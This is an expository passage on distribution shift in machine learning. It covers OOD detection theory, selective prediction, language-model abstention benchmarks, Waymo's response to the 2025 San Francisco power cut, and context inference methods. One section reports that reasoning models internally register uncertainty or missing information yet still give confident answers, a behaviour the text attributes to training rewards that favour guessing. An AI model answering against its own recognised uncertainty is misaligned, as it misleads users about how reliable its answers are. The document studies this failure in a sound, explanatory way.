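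Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the observation that the most probable inputs need not be typical. For example, if 10,000 numbers each come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the point where every number is 0, but samples almost always lie at a distance of about 100 from that point. An input could therefore be unfamiliar because its likelihood is too high. Li and colleagues reply that "typical" depends on what one measures. The all-zero point has a very unusual distance from the centre, but the average of its numbers is 0, exactly as expected.

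Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead blame errors in the models' estimates of P(X). This seems right for clothing and digits, since a perfect model of clothing pictures would assign almost no probability to a picture of a digit.

If the distributions overlap, however, even a perfect model of P(X) may be a poor detector. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x), and P(x) is only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have variance 1. An input of −3 is improbable but almost certainly familiar. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar inputs ranks −3 as less familiar than 2, and its AUROC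 is 0.86. If we replace the model's mean of 0 with a huge negative number, the model describes the data very badly, but the detector now ranks lower numbers as more familiar and its AUROC rises to 0.92.

Newer generative models have the problem too. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. This kind of model generates images by removing noise step by step. It did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist photographs as unfamiliar but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct pictures of textures from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

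### When detection can be learned at all

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assuming something about which unfamiliar inputs are relevant. Whatever score a detector uses, the unfamiliar inputs might be exactly those it scores as familiar.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out which assumptions would be enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, converges to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the assumptions allow. Unlike ordinary classification, detection cannot meet a standard like this without assumptions about the distributions.

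Overlap is one obstacle. Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar inputs look exactly alike, and that the rest are easy to tell apart. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting the lookalikes gives an error rate of 2% and rejecting them gives 18%. If 90% are unfamiliar, it is the other way round. The best rule depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. In general, writing α for the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if:

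lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

This has to hold for every α below 1, which means a detector must be able to do well on one group without losing accuracy on the other. In the example, the right-hand side is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, but the left-hand side is 2% when α is 10%.

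Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable, because a finite sample doesn't determine where the familiar inputs end and the unfamiliar ones begin. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then unlearnable for any family of rules with limited flexibility, provided that some of its rules accept infinitely many inputs and that, for every input, at least one rule rejects it. (Limited flexibility means a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way.) Neural networks of a fixed size generally fall into this category. Fully connected networks can learn detection without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this is little help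 in practice.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility theorems for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under stronger assumptions. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal for the familiar inputs and for every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. Under suitable conditions, it is also learnable when a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and they leave open when it is possible to detect unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

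Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more encouraging results by letting the number of examples needed depend on the actual distribution, instead of requiring one number that is enough for all distributions. Detection is then learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if the two don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. The absence of overlap alone is still not enough. In the minimum-distance case, their algorithm accepts an input only if no distribution compatible with the examples would make it unfamiliar, which in effect means accepting whatever lies within the minimum distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate.

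### Whether broad pretraining supplies the features

Whether there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on how one measures distance. Dogs and cats are easy to tell apart in photographs, but the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks hardly separated them. A detector that uses a network's features needs some features that the training task did not require the network to learn.

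A detector also has to ignore most differences, because every new photograph differs from all earlier ones in some way. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the pictures show dogs and all breeds within a species are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learns these frequencies correctly will rate every dog as far less familiar than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals. Which differences matter depends on the detector's purpose. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A rare European traffic sign may be nearly absent from its training images but is still within its intended domain, whereas a Chinese sign is outside it. The network may rate both signs as equally unfamiliar, so telling them apart requires the designers' specification.

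One reply is that modern networks no longer learn from one narrow task, and a network pretrained on a huge variety of images will probably have learned what separates cats from dogs, whatever its later task. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. When the threshold on the largest logit was set to accept 95% of familiar images, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet also accepted 80% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 45%. Across 54 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images.

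Prior exposure to the supposedly unfamiliar images explains some of the best results. Detection improved sharply, with almost no change in accuracy, in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-OOD. Such exposure may be fine for a detector in use, but the results do not show how the network would handle something that was missing from its pretraining as well.

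Larger networks still had the two original problems. For ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five percentage points short of perfect, and Li and colleagues found that this error falls very slowly as networks grow. The best of six detection scores remained well below the oracle, and much of that gap disappeared when Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the relevant features. Broad pretraining therefore supplies many of the missing features, but a detector still has to pick out the ones that matter without having seen the inputs it is meant to detect.

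## Declining or asking for help instead of adapting

A person who cannot read Greek can still see that a page is in Greek and hand it to someone who can. Perhaps AI systems could deal with distribution shift in the same way. A system that recognised when a case was beyond its competence and stopped would not have to model context, causes or motives, because whoever took over would do that.

Declining or asking for help works only if the system can recognise its limits without the understanding it lacks, and if stopping does less harm than a wrong answer.

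### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system answers if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the proportion of inputs it answers. A higher threshold reduces coverage and, if more confident answers are more likely to be correct, the error rate among the answers.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. On 400 of them its confidence is above 90%, and it gets 384 of those right. On another 300 its confidence is between 70% and 90%, and it gets 240 right. On the last 300 it is less confident and gets 150 right. If a wrong answer costs 10 points and an abstention costs 1, the possible rules compare as follows:

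| Rule | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 226 | 22.6% | 2,260 |
| Answer above 70% | 70% | 76 | 10.9% | 1,060 |
| Answer above 90% | 40% | 16 | 4.0% | 760 |
| Abstain from everything | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |

In general, if p is the probability that an answer is right, the system should answer when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer < cost of abstaining

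With the penalties above, the system should answer only if p is more than 0.9. If abstaining carried the same penalty as a wrong answer, the system should answer however unsure it was.

The calculation depends on a given confidence score corresponding to the same accuracy in use as it did when the designers chose the threshold. Suppose the questions change, and the system is still more than 90% confident on 400 of them but gets only 240 of those right. The 90% rule now loses 2,200 points, more than twice as many as abstaining from everything would. The confidence scores look the same as before, so the system doesn't abstain more often. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but such detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs, and this shift might not involve any.

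### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

The designers of a classifier for cats and dogs can say which images lie outside its training distribution. It is much harder to say which questions lie outside the training distribution of a language model trained on most of the public web. The training text covers nearly every topic, so almost any question resembles something in it, but most questions longer than a sentence or two are new word for word. Neither fact is enough to predict whether the answer will be right. A model may correctly add two long numbers that nobody has ever added in print, and it may repeat a popular misconception because the training text contained it thousands of times. Developers also train the model further on conversations and problems, so it isn't obvious which distribution a new question should be compared with.

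Researchers therefore often ask whether a model should answer a question, rather than whether the question is out-of-distribution. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six situations in which a model should not answer definitively. The table includes the most relevant of these, along with requests outside a system's remit, which the paper does not cover.

| Case | Example | What reveals it |
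|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Where was this obscure basketball player born? | The name is unfamiliar |
| Nobody knows the fact | Is there life in the nearest galaxy? | Knowledge of what people have found out, though the wording often helps |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Knowledge that leopards have no wings |
| Missing information | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | Knowledge that the answer depends on the dog's weight |
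| The answer has changed since training | Who is the current champion? | Knowledge that champions change, and today's date |
| Outside the remit | A customer asks a bank's assistant for a diagnosis | The bank's instructions, or a good guess at what the bank wants |

Only the first case depends mainly on familiarity. Leopards, wings and birds are all familiar. The question about the champion is familiar too, but its answer has changed, which is a concept shift. The model may be able to answer a request outside the remit well.

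*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) explains most of these failures by treating a model that should have abstained as having answered a different question from the one the user asked. This fits the dog example well, since a model that gives a dose must have assumed some weight. It fits the basketball player example less well, because a model that invents a birthplace has answered the right question incorrectly.

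### How often language models abstain

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. For some of the mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary test problems and deleted everything before the final question, including the information needed to solve them. They count a response as an abstention if it expresses ignorance, adds a relevant caveat or points out what is wrong with the question. Another language model judges the responses, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

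Researchers tested whether 20 models would abstain from questions they couldn't answer. Some models abstained almost every time they should have on one set of questions with unknown answers, but some almost never did on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did no better on average, even when the researchers compared versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

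Models trained to reason step by step were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. The decline also occurred in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models write more before answering, it solved more of the solvable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

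They suspect the training reward is to blame. If a right answer earns one point while wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. In the formula above, abstaining and being wrong then carry the same penalty, so the best threshold is zero. Changing the reward should therefore change the behaviour, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement named in its title. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) more directly trains a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer.

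These models sometimes seem to notice the problem and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that their claim of a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty" is too strong. The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer, and instructions describing when to abstain made them abstain more often without many more unnecessary abstentions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain in their answers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models solved most of the solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information. It attributes part of this failure to models that recognise that information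 is missing and answer anyway. Better training could therefore fix some of the problem, at least for missing information, without giving the model new knowledge.

The models tested in AbstentionBench are now old. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, both with an option to abstain. The first version included the right answer, and the second replaced it with another wrong answer. A model that could identify the right answer would choose it in the first version and abstain in the second.

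Removing the right answer increased abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
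| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false. That seems harsh, because a model that can't identify the answer is right to abstain even if the answer is on the list. Their figures imply that when Astra chose an option in the first version, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with less than 60% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Astra left many questions unanswered but was much more accurate on the ones it answered, which is the purpose of selective prediction.

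In the second version, which removed the right option, Astra still chose a wrong option 26% of the time. One would expect it to reject nearly all the options, because when the right option was present, it answered 37% of the questions and got nearly all of those right. It may often have picked the most plausible option on the list without knowing the finding itself. Some of the questions may also be faulty, since language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic researcher reviewed them.

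### Internal signals of not knowing

If models sometimes have information showing that they should abstain, it may be possible to read it directly from their internal activity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

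One feature was active almost exclusively on known names and another on unknown names, across all four types. The second feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". It was also active more often on titles of songs released after the model's training ended, so it works on at least one natural shift.

These features affect whether the model answers or refuses. When the researchers artificially increased the "unknown" feature, the smaller model refused nearly every question, including one about a famous player. Increasing the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. These changes were about twice the usual size of the model's whole internal state at that point, so by themselves they are weak evidence of the features' normal role. But removing the "unknown" feature from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals, which suggests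 that the model normally relies on it. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama.

This is a working example of a system that recognises a limit through familiarity. Its weakness is that a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact somebody asks about.

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, more directly predict whether a language model's answer will be right. They train a small detector that reads one of the model's middle layers and makes the prediction either from the question alone, before the model has written anything, or from the question and answer together. The AUROC here measures how well the detector separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

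To test the detector under shift, they trained it on one of four question collections and tested it on the others, using the model Qwen2.5-7B. The collections contain trivia, search-engine queries, questions about particular people and things, and multiple-choice questions from professional fields. Most AUROC values were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector was given only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it was also given the answer. So some of what the detector learned carries over to other collections. But this shift is fairly mild, since nearly all the questions have a short, definite answer.

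How much accuracy a user would gain is less clear. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that the model got 85.7% of the trivia questions right when it answered all of them and 95.6% when it answered only the 60% with the highest scores, but elsewhere they give its accuracy on the same collection as 56.7%. If that is correct, even a perfect detector could reach only 94.5% when answering 60% of the questions, because the model would have right answers to only 56.7% of them. The AUROC values do not depend on this accuracy figure.

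They also acknowledge that the detector cannot recognise mistakes in the model's reasoning, or errors that the model learned from false training data. For example, a widespread misconception is very familiar to the model even though it is wrong.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, directly tested whether familiarity is enough, using five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, he asked the smallest model about real and invented countries. The model's confidence in its answers separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. He then used real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. Detectors based on the models' confidence performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, because the models answered questions with false premises just as confidently as sound ones.

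Asking the models to check the premises did not help much. With that instruction, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama objected more often but was not much better at telling false premises from sound ones. It objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. About a quarter of the questions on the forum have a false premise, so only about 30% of its objections there would be justified.

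Wagner got better results from the models' internal activity, where simple detectors recognised false premises with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.78. When he gave Llama the instruction only for questions that such a detector had flagged, it objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. On the forum, about half of these objections would be justified. The model therefore had some relevant knowledge that its confidence did not reflect. Many objections also misidentified what was false. Larger models know more and may do better, and Wagner does not claim that the pattern holds for them.

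A model can recognise an invented country because the name is unfamiliar, but to recognise a false premise it needs to know something about the subject. To notice that information is missing, it has to know what the answer depends on. Abstaining correctly when a premise is false or information is missing therefore requires some of the understanding needed to answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

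On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless taxis responded. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can go ahead, and it waits for the reply. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

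This can happen quickly. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually receive five, so nobody waits long. If an outage raises the number to 20 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait another half hour for its reply. Each car is following the same sensible rule as before, but the rule relies on other cars not needing help at the same time, and a shift that affects the whole city makes many of them need it at once.

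The waiting cars got in the way of people responding to other emergencies. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and in one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. The hotline was meant for when a car had to be moved, but Waymo said at a city hearing that the same surge in requests that delayed its answers to the cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

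Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account largely supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not adapted them to the size of its fleet. Waymo does not say how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the delayed cars could have safely gone ahead on their own.

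One remedy is to require companies to keep backup staff for such failures, as Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The company would have to pay these staff even though they would have little to do on most days.

Waymo chose to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". From one intersection, a car may be unable to tell whether a single traffic light is broken or the whole city is dark, and the best response differs. If only one light is out, asking for confirmation does little harm, but in a large outage it can block the road. Giving the cars this context in effect reduced their need for help.

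Information about power cuts does not help with other disruptions, such as floods. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### When stopping is safe and when it does harm

Stopping is a good substitute for adapting if nothing gets worse while the system waits and a competent person can take over in time. A language model that asks for a dog's weight before answering delays the owner by a minute. A program that sorts loan applications can set an unusual one aside until the next morning. Someone still has to check that there will be enough people to review them when a shift makes hundreds of applications unusual on the same day, and a system that sets too many aside is safe but not very useful.

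Stopping is harmful when events continue without the system. An autopilot cannot stop a plane in mid-air, and a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency still makes a decision if it leaves an unfamiliar case at the bottom of the list. In such situations, designers need a safe fallback, such as having a self-driving car pull over to the side of the road. This is harder than stopping because the system has to carry out the fallback under the same unfamiliar conditions.

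Many systems face both kinds of situation. In principle, the rule for selective prediction handles this, because the threshold for going ahead is lower when abstaining would do more harm. But someone has to estimate that harm. If designers do so in advance for the conditions they expect, the system needs no model of what its stopping will cause. A shift can make their estimate wrong, though, just as it can the system's answers. A car waiting at a dark intersection is a minor nuisance on an ordinary evening but a serious obstacle when a fire engine is behind it. To choose correctly between waiting and driving on, either the car or someone advising it has to predict what will happen if it stays.

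## Inferring which context the system is in

Waymo could send its cars information about power cuts. Often nobody can send a system such information, so it has to infer the context from what it observes.

### Shorts, ice cream and sun

The AI researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger use an everyday example. On sunny days people wear shorts and buy ice cream. A system has to predict from people's clothes whether they will buy ice cream, and it cannot observe the weather. Suppose that people in shorts buy ice cream with a probability of 0.9 when the sun is out and 0.1 when it isn't. (Kirk and Krueger's own numbers are slightly different.)

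In one town, 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny. The right prediction for someone in shorts is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

In a cloudier town, where only 20% of shorts days are sunny, the right prediction is 0.26. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns predicts 0.5, which is wrong in both places.

Kirk and Krueger argue that more varied data cannot fix this. More data from the same two towns only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Data from every town in the world, including the one where the system will be used, would give a prediction that suits a town of average sunniness. To do better, the model needs information about which town each example comes from, so it can learn a separate prediction for each. They fear large models trained to predict a fixed collection of data will keep relying on correlations like this one, however large the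 collection gets.

They also worry about what happens when people use such a model to make decisions. An ice cream seller who hands out free shorts will gain nothing, because shorts don't make anyone want ice cream. Knowing the town would correct the prediction to 0.74 or 0.26 but would not reveal that the plan will fail.

### Inferring the weather from other clues

One objection raised in reply to Kirk and Krueger's *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* is that a deep neural network can discover variables that nobody recorded. Real data contain more than whether people wear shorts. If they also show people putting on sunscreen, a network may infer that a hidden variable explains the shorts, the sunscreen and the ice cream.

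How much this helps depends on how good the clues are. Suppose the system also observes whether a passer-by is wearing sunglasses, as 90% of people do in the sun and 10% do otherwise. If it sees both shorts and sunglasses, a model trained on both towns predicts 0.82. The right prediction is 0.88 in the sunny town and 0.65 in the cloudy one, so the model is still wrong in both, but by less than before. If the system observes ten passers-by, it can almost always tell whether the sun is out, and the right prediction is close to 0.9 or 0.1 in either town. P(Y|X) is nearly the same in both towns because X includes enough information about the weather.

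Kirk and Krueger answered that a network trained on a fixed dataset could hypothesise such variables but could never know which were correct without labels for the settings or data from interventions. The reply had mentioned Mendel, who discovered the factors behind inheritance without observing them, but Kirk and Krueger pointed out that he had needed to intervene to do so.

Observational data alone do not settle what causes what, just as hospital records of drugs and recoveries do not settle what a drug does. But a system that only has to predict ice cream sales does not need to know that the hidden variable is the sun. It can use any variable that sorts the days in the same way. However, the clues it relies on can stop working. If sunglasses become fashionable in the cloudy town, the network will treat grey days as sunny.

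"Cannot" is therefore too strong when the data contain many independent clues to the context. A language model usually receives enough text to tell a legal contract from a joke, even if nobody labelled its training data by source. Kirk and Krueger's argument holds when the input doesn't indicate the context.

### When other inputs reveal the context

The clues can also come from other inputs. If people wear shorts more often in the sunny town, a system can guess which town it is in from what a hundred people are wearing, even without data on who bought ice cream.

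Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when such a batch can help. Write E for the environment, such as the town, and S for the other unlabelled inputs from it. The batch can improve predictions only if

I(E; S | X) > 0 and I(Y; E | X) > 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first condition means that the other inputs contain information about the environment that X alone does not. The second means that knowing the environment improves the prediction of Y from X. If the batch identifies the environment with certainty, the two conditions are also sufficient.

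Under covariate shift the second condition fails, since P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. Real data can fail either condition. In a collection of images in several artistic styles, Müller and colleagues found that a single image was enough to identify the style, so a batch added nothing. In a collection of pictures of household and office objects, a batch did help to identify the environment, but a classifier given the true environment was no more accurate. Designers can therefore first test whether giving the model the true environment helps. If it doesn't, inferring the environment won't help either.

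A system also cannot use a batch of inputs to distinguish environments that produce the same inputs, such as the clinic's outbreak and its faulty thermometer. If the training data include many outbreaks and no faulty thermometers, the system will learn to infer an outbreak from a high share of fevers. That may be a sensible guess, but it is based on the clinics in the training data, and the new readings don't confirm it.

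An environment may also be unlike any in the training data. Müller and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in spring, summer and autumn, then tested it in winter. Its mean squared error rose from 2.1 to 5.7, only slightly below the 6.1 of a model that ignored context. But its summary of a batch of inputs separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.58 for a detector that looked at single inputs. The system could therefore have been used to flag winter as unfamiliar, even though it couldn't predict rentals accurately in that season.

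A system that recognises an unfamiliar environment can switch to a more cautious model. To test this, researchers used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape gave the right answer only 75% of the time. The background colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment. An ordinary model relied on the colour and got 85% right in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. A model that used only the shape got about 73% in both. A system that switched between the two models based on the batch of images got 84% and 73%.

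This is a good result, but someone has to supply the cautious model, and the system doesn't identify what changed. A system that had inferred that the colours were reversed could have predicted the opposite of what the colour suggested and got 90% right.

### Practising adaptation during training

A handwritten character might be an "a" or a "2" with a loop. If the writer's other 2s have no loops, it is probably an "a". A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses this example to explain adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which trains a system to draw such conclusions without labels.

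ARM needs training data sorted into groups, for instance by writer. In each training step, the system receives a batch from one writer and adapts to it without seeing the labels. The training procedure then uses the labels to measure the adapted system's errors, and changes both the system and its way of adapting to reduce them. After thousands of these steps, the system adapts to new writers in the same way. Systems trained this way learned to predict "a" in the ambiguous case, provided the batch contained enough of the writer's other "a"s and "2"s.

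ARM compresses the batch into a summary or a general adjustment, which may lose the one example that matters. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, instead let the network look back at every earlier input from the same environment, much as a language model looks back at earlier words. They call this in-context risk minimisation (ICRM). They compared it with ARM, with ordinary training, and with TENT, a method that adjusts a trained model in use so that its predictions become more confident. The table gives the average accuracy in new environments, in per cent:

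| Method | Unlabelled examples | New writers | New hospital | New image corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not used | 79.3 | 68.6 | 31.8 |
| ARM | 0 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| ARM | 100 | 84.6 | 59.7 | 31.0 |
| TENT | 0 | 78.1 | 67.9 | 31.7 |
| TENT | 100 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 2.1 |
| ICRM | 0 | 78.7 | 92.0 | 38.3 |
| ICRM | 100 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 39.2 |

ICRM's results on handwriting look like real inference of context. Its accuracy rose by about nine points with examples from the new writer, and 25 examples gave nearly the whole gain. For the writer on whom it was least accurate, accuracy rose from about 60% to 71%.

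The other two columns are harder to interpret. When detecting tumours in the new hospital, ICRM was already far ahead of ordinary training before it saw any other images, and additional images made it slightly worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context helps the network extract better features from each image. That may well be true, but it is a different benefit from inferring which hospital the images come from.

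Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained ICRM on sequences that mixed all the environments together, so earlier inputs carried no information about the current one. With 25 examples, accuracy on new writers was 81%, compared with 87% when the training data were sorted by writer. Mixing made almost no difference in the new hospital or on corrupted images. They quote the researcher Léon Bottou's remark that nature does not shuffle data, as standard training does. Shuffling can destroy the information that a system would need to learn about context.

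Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. ARM did worse than ordinary training in the new hospital, with or without examples. TENT did very well there, but its accuracy on corrupted images fell from 32% to 2%, probably because making predictions more confident does not make them correct.

### How far the new environment can be from the old ones

Gupta and colleagues also prove what ICRM does in an idealised case. Without any context it behaves like a model trained on all environments together, which in the ice cream example means predicting 0.5. As the context grows, its loss approaches that of a model that knows the environment:

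H(Y | X, C_t) → H(Y | X, E)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and C_t is the context after t inputs. The theorem assumes that a long enough context reveals everything relevant about the environment.

That result covers environments from the training data. For new ones, the analysis assumes that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution or can be converted to one. Under this assumption, an ideal algorithm of this kind makes the best possible predictions if the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its two classes swapped.

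This condition is needed because unlabelled inputs can form two clusters without indicating which is which. Suppose that healthy patients score 1 on average on a blood test and ill ones score 3, and that a new laboratory's machine produces clusters around 3 and 5. If the machine reads two points too high, the healthy patients are at 3 and the ill ones at 5. That arrangement is closer to the old pattern than to its reverse, so the system will label everyone correctly. But if the new laboratory uses a different test on which illness lowers the score, the ill patients are at 3 and the healthy ones at 5. The inputs look the same as in the first case, so the system will assign the same labels and get nearly everybody wrong.

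### In-context learning in language models

The idea behind ICRM comes from language models. Given the prompt "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-", a good model continues with "Madrid" without being told that the task is to name capitals. It infers the task from the examples with no change to its parameters, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The language model also sees the answers to the earlier examples, whereas ARM and ICRM adapt to unlabelled inputs.

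Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish two abilities. In skill recognition, the model picks out a pattern that it learned in training. In skill learning, it learns a new one from the prompt. A common account of skill recognition treats the pattern, or "concept", as a hidden variable:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

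This has the same form as the calculation that gave 0.74, with the concept in place of the sun. Suppose a model has learned about the sunny town and the cloudy town and assigns them equal probability. It then receives data on four people in shorts, three of whom buy ice cream. The probability that it is in the sunny town rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and its predicted probability that the next person in shorts buys ice cream rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

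In a third town, where the sun never shines and the right prediction is 0.1, the model will soon assign almost all its probability to the cloudy town and predict 0.26. More examples will not bring the prediction any lower, because the model can only assign probability to towns it has already learned. To reach 0.1, it would have to learn a new pattern.

Evidence suggests that networks can infer which context they are in, within limits. In experiments that Mao and colleagues review, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on examples generated by linear functions. Transformers trained on a few functions chose among those functions, while those trained on many could fit a new function about as well as the standard statistical method does. Other transformers learned decision trees and small neural networks from their prompts, but only if they had been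 trained on functions of the same general type.

Varied training therefore did more than increase the number of contexts the networks knew, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Kirk and Krueger. But most of these networks had fewer than six layers, and the researchers trained them specifically to fit functions, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to large models trained on text.

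### Robots trained in varied simulators

A robot can learn about its context by acting. This matters because engineers often train robots in simulators, and no simulator exactly reproduces the friction, weight and wear of a real machine. A common solution is to vary these quantities at random between simulated runs. The robot's network doesn't receive their values, but if it has a memory, it can learn to estimate them from what happens when the robot moves.

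In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, making the simulator's physics more varied as the network improved. After training, the researchers could partly predict quantities such as the cube's size from the network's memory. When they erased the memory partway through a simulated run, the hand slowed down for a while and then recovered. The network had learned to estimate the cube's size without being programmed to, because a hand that adjusts to the size drops the cube less often.

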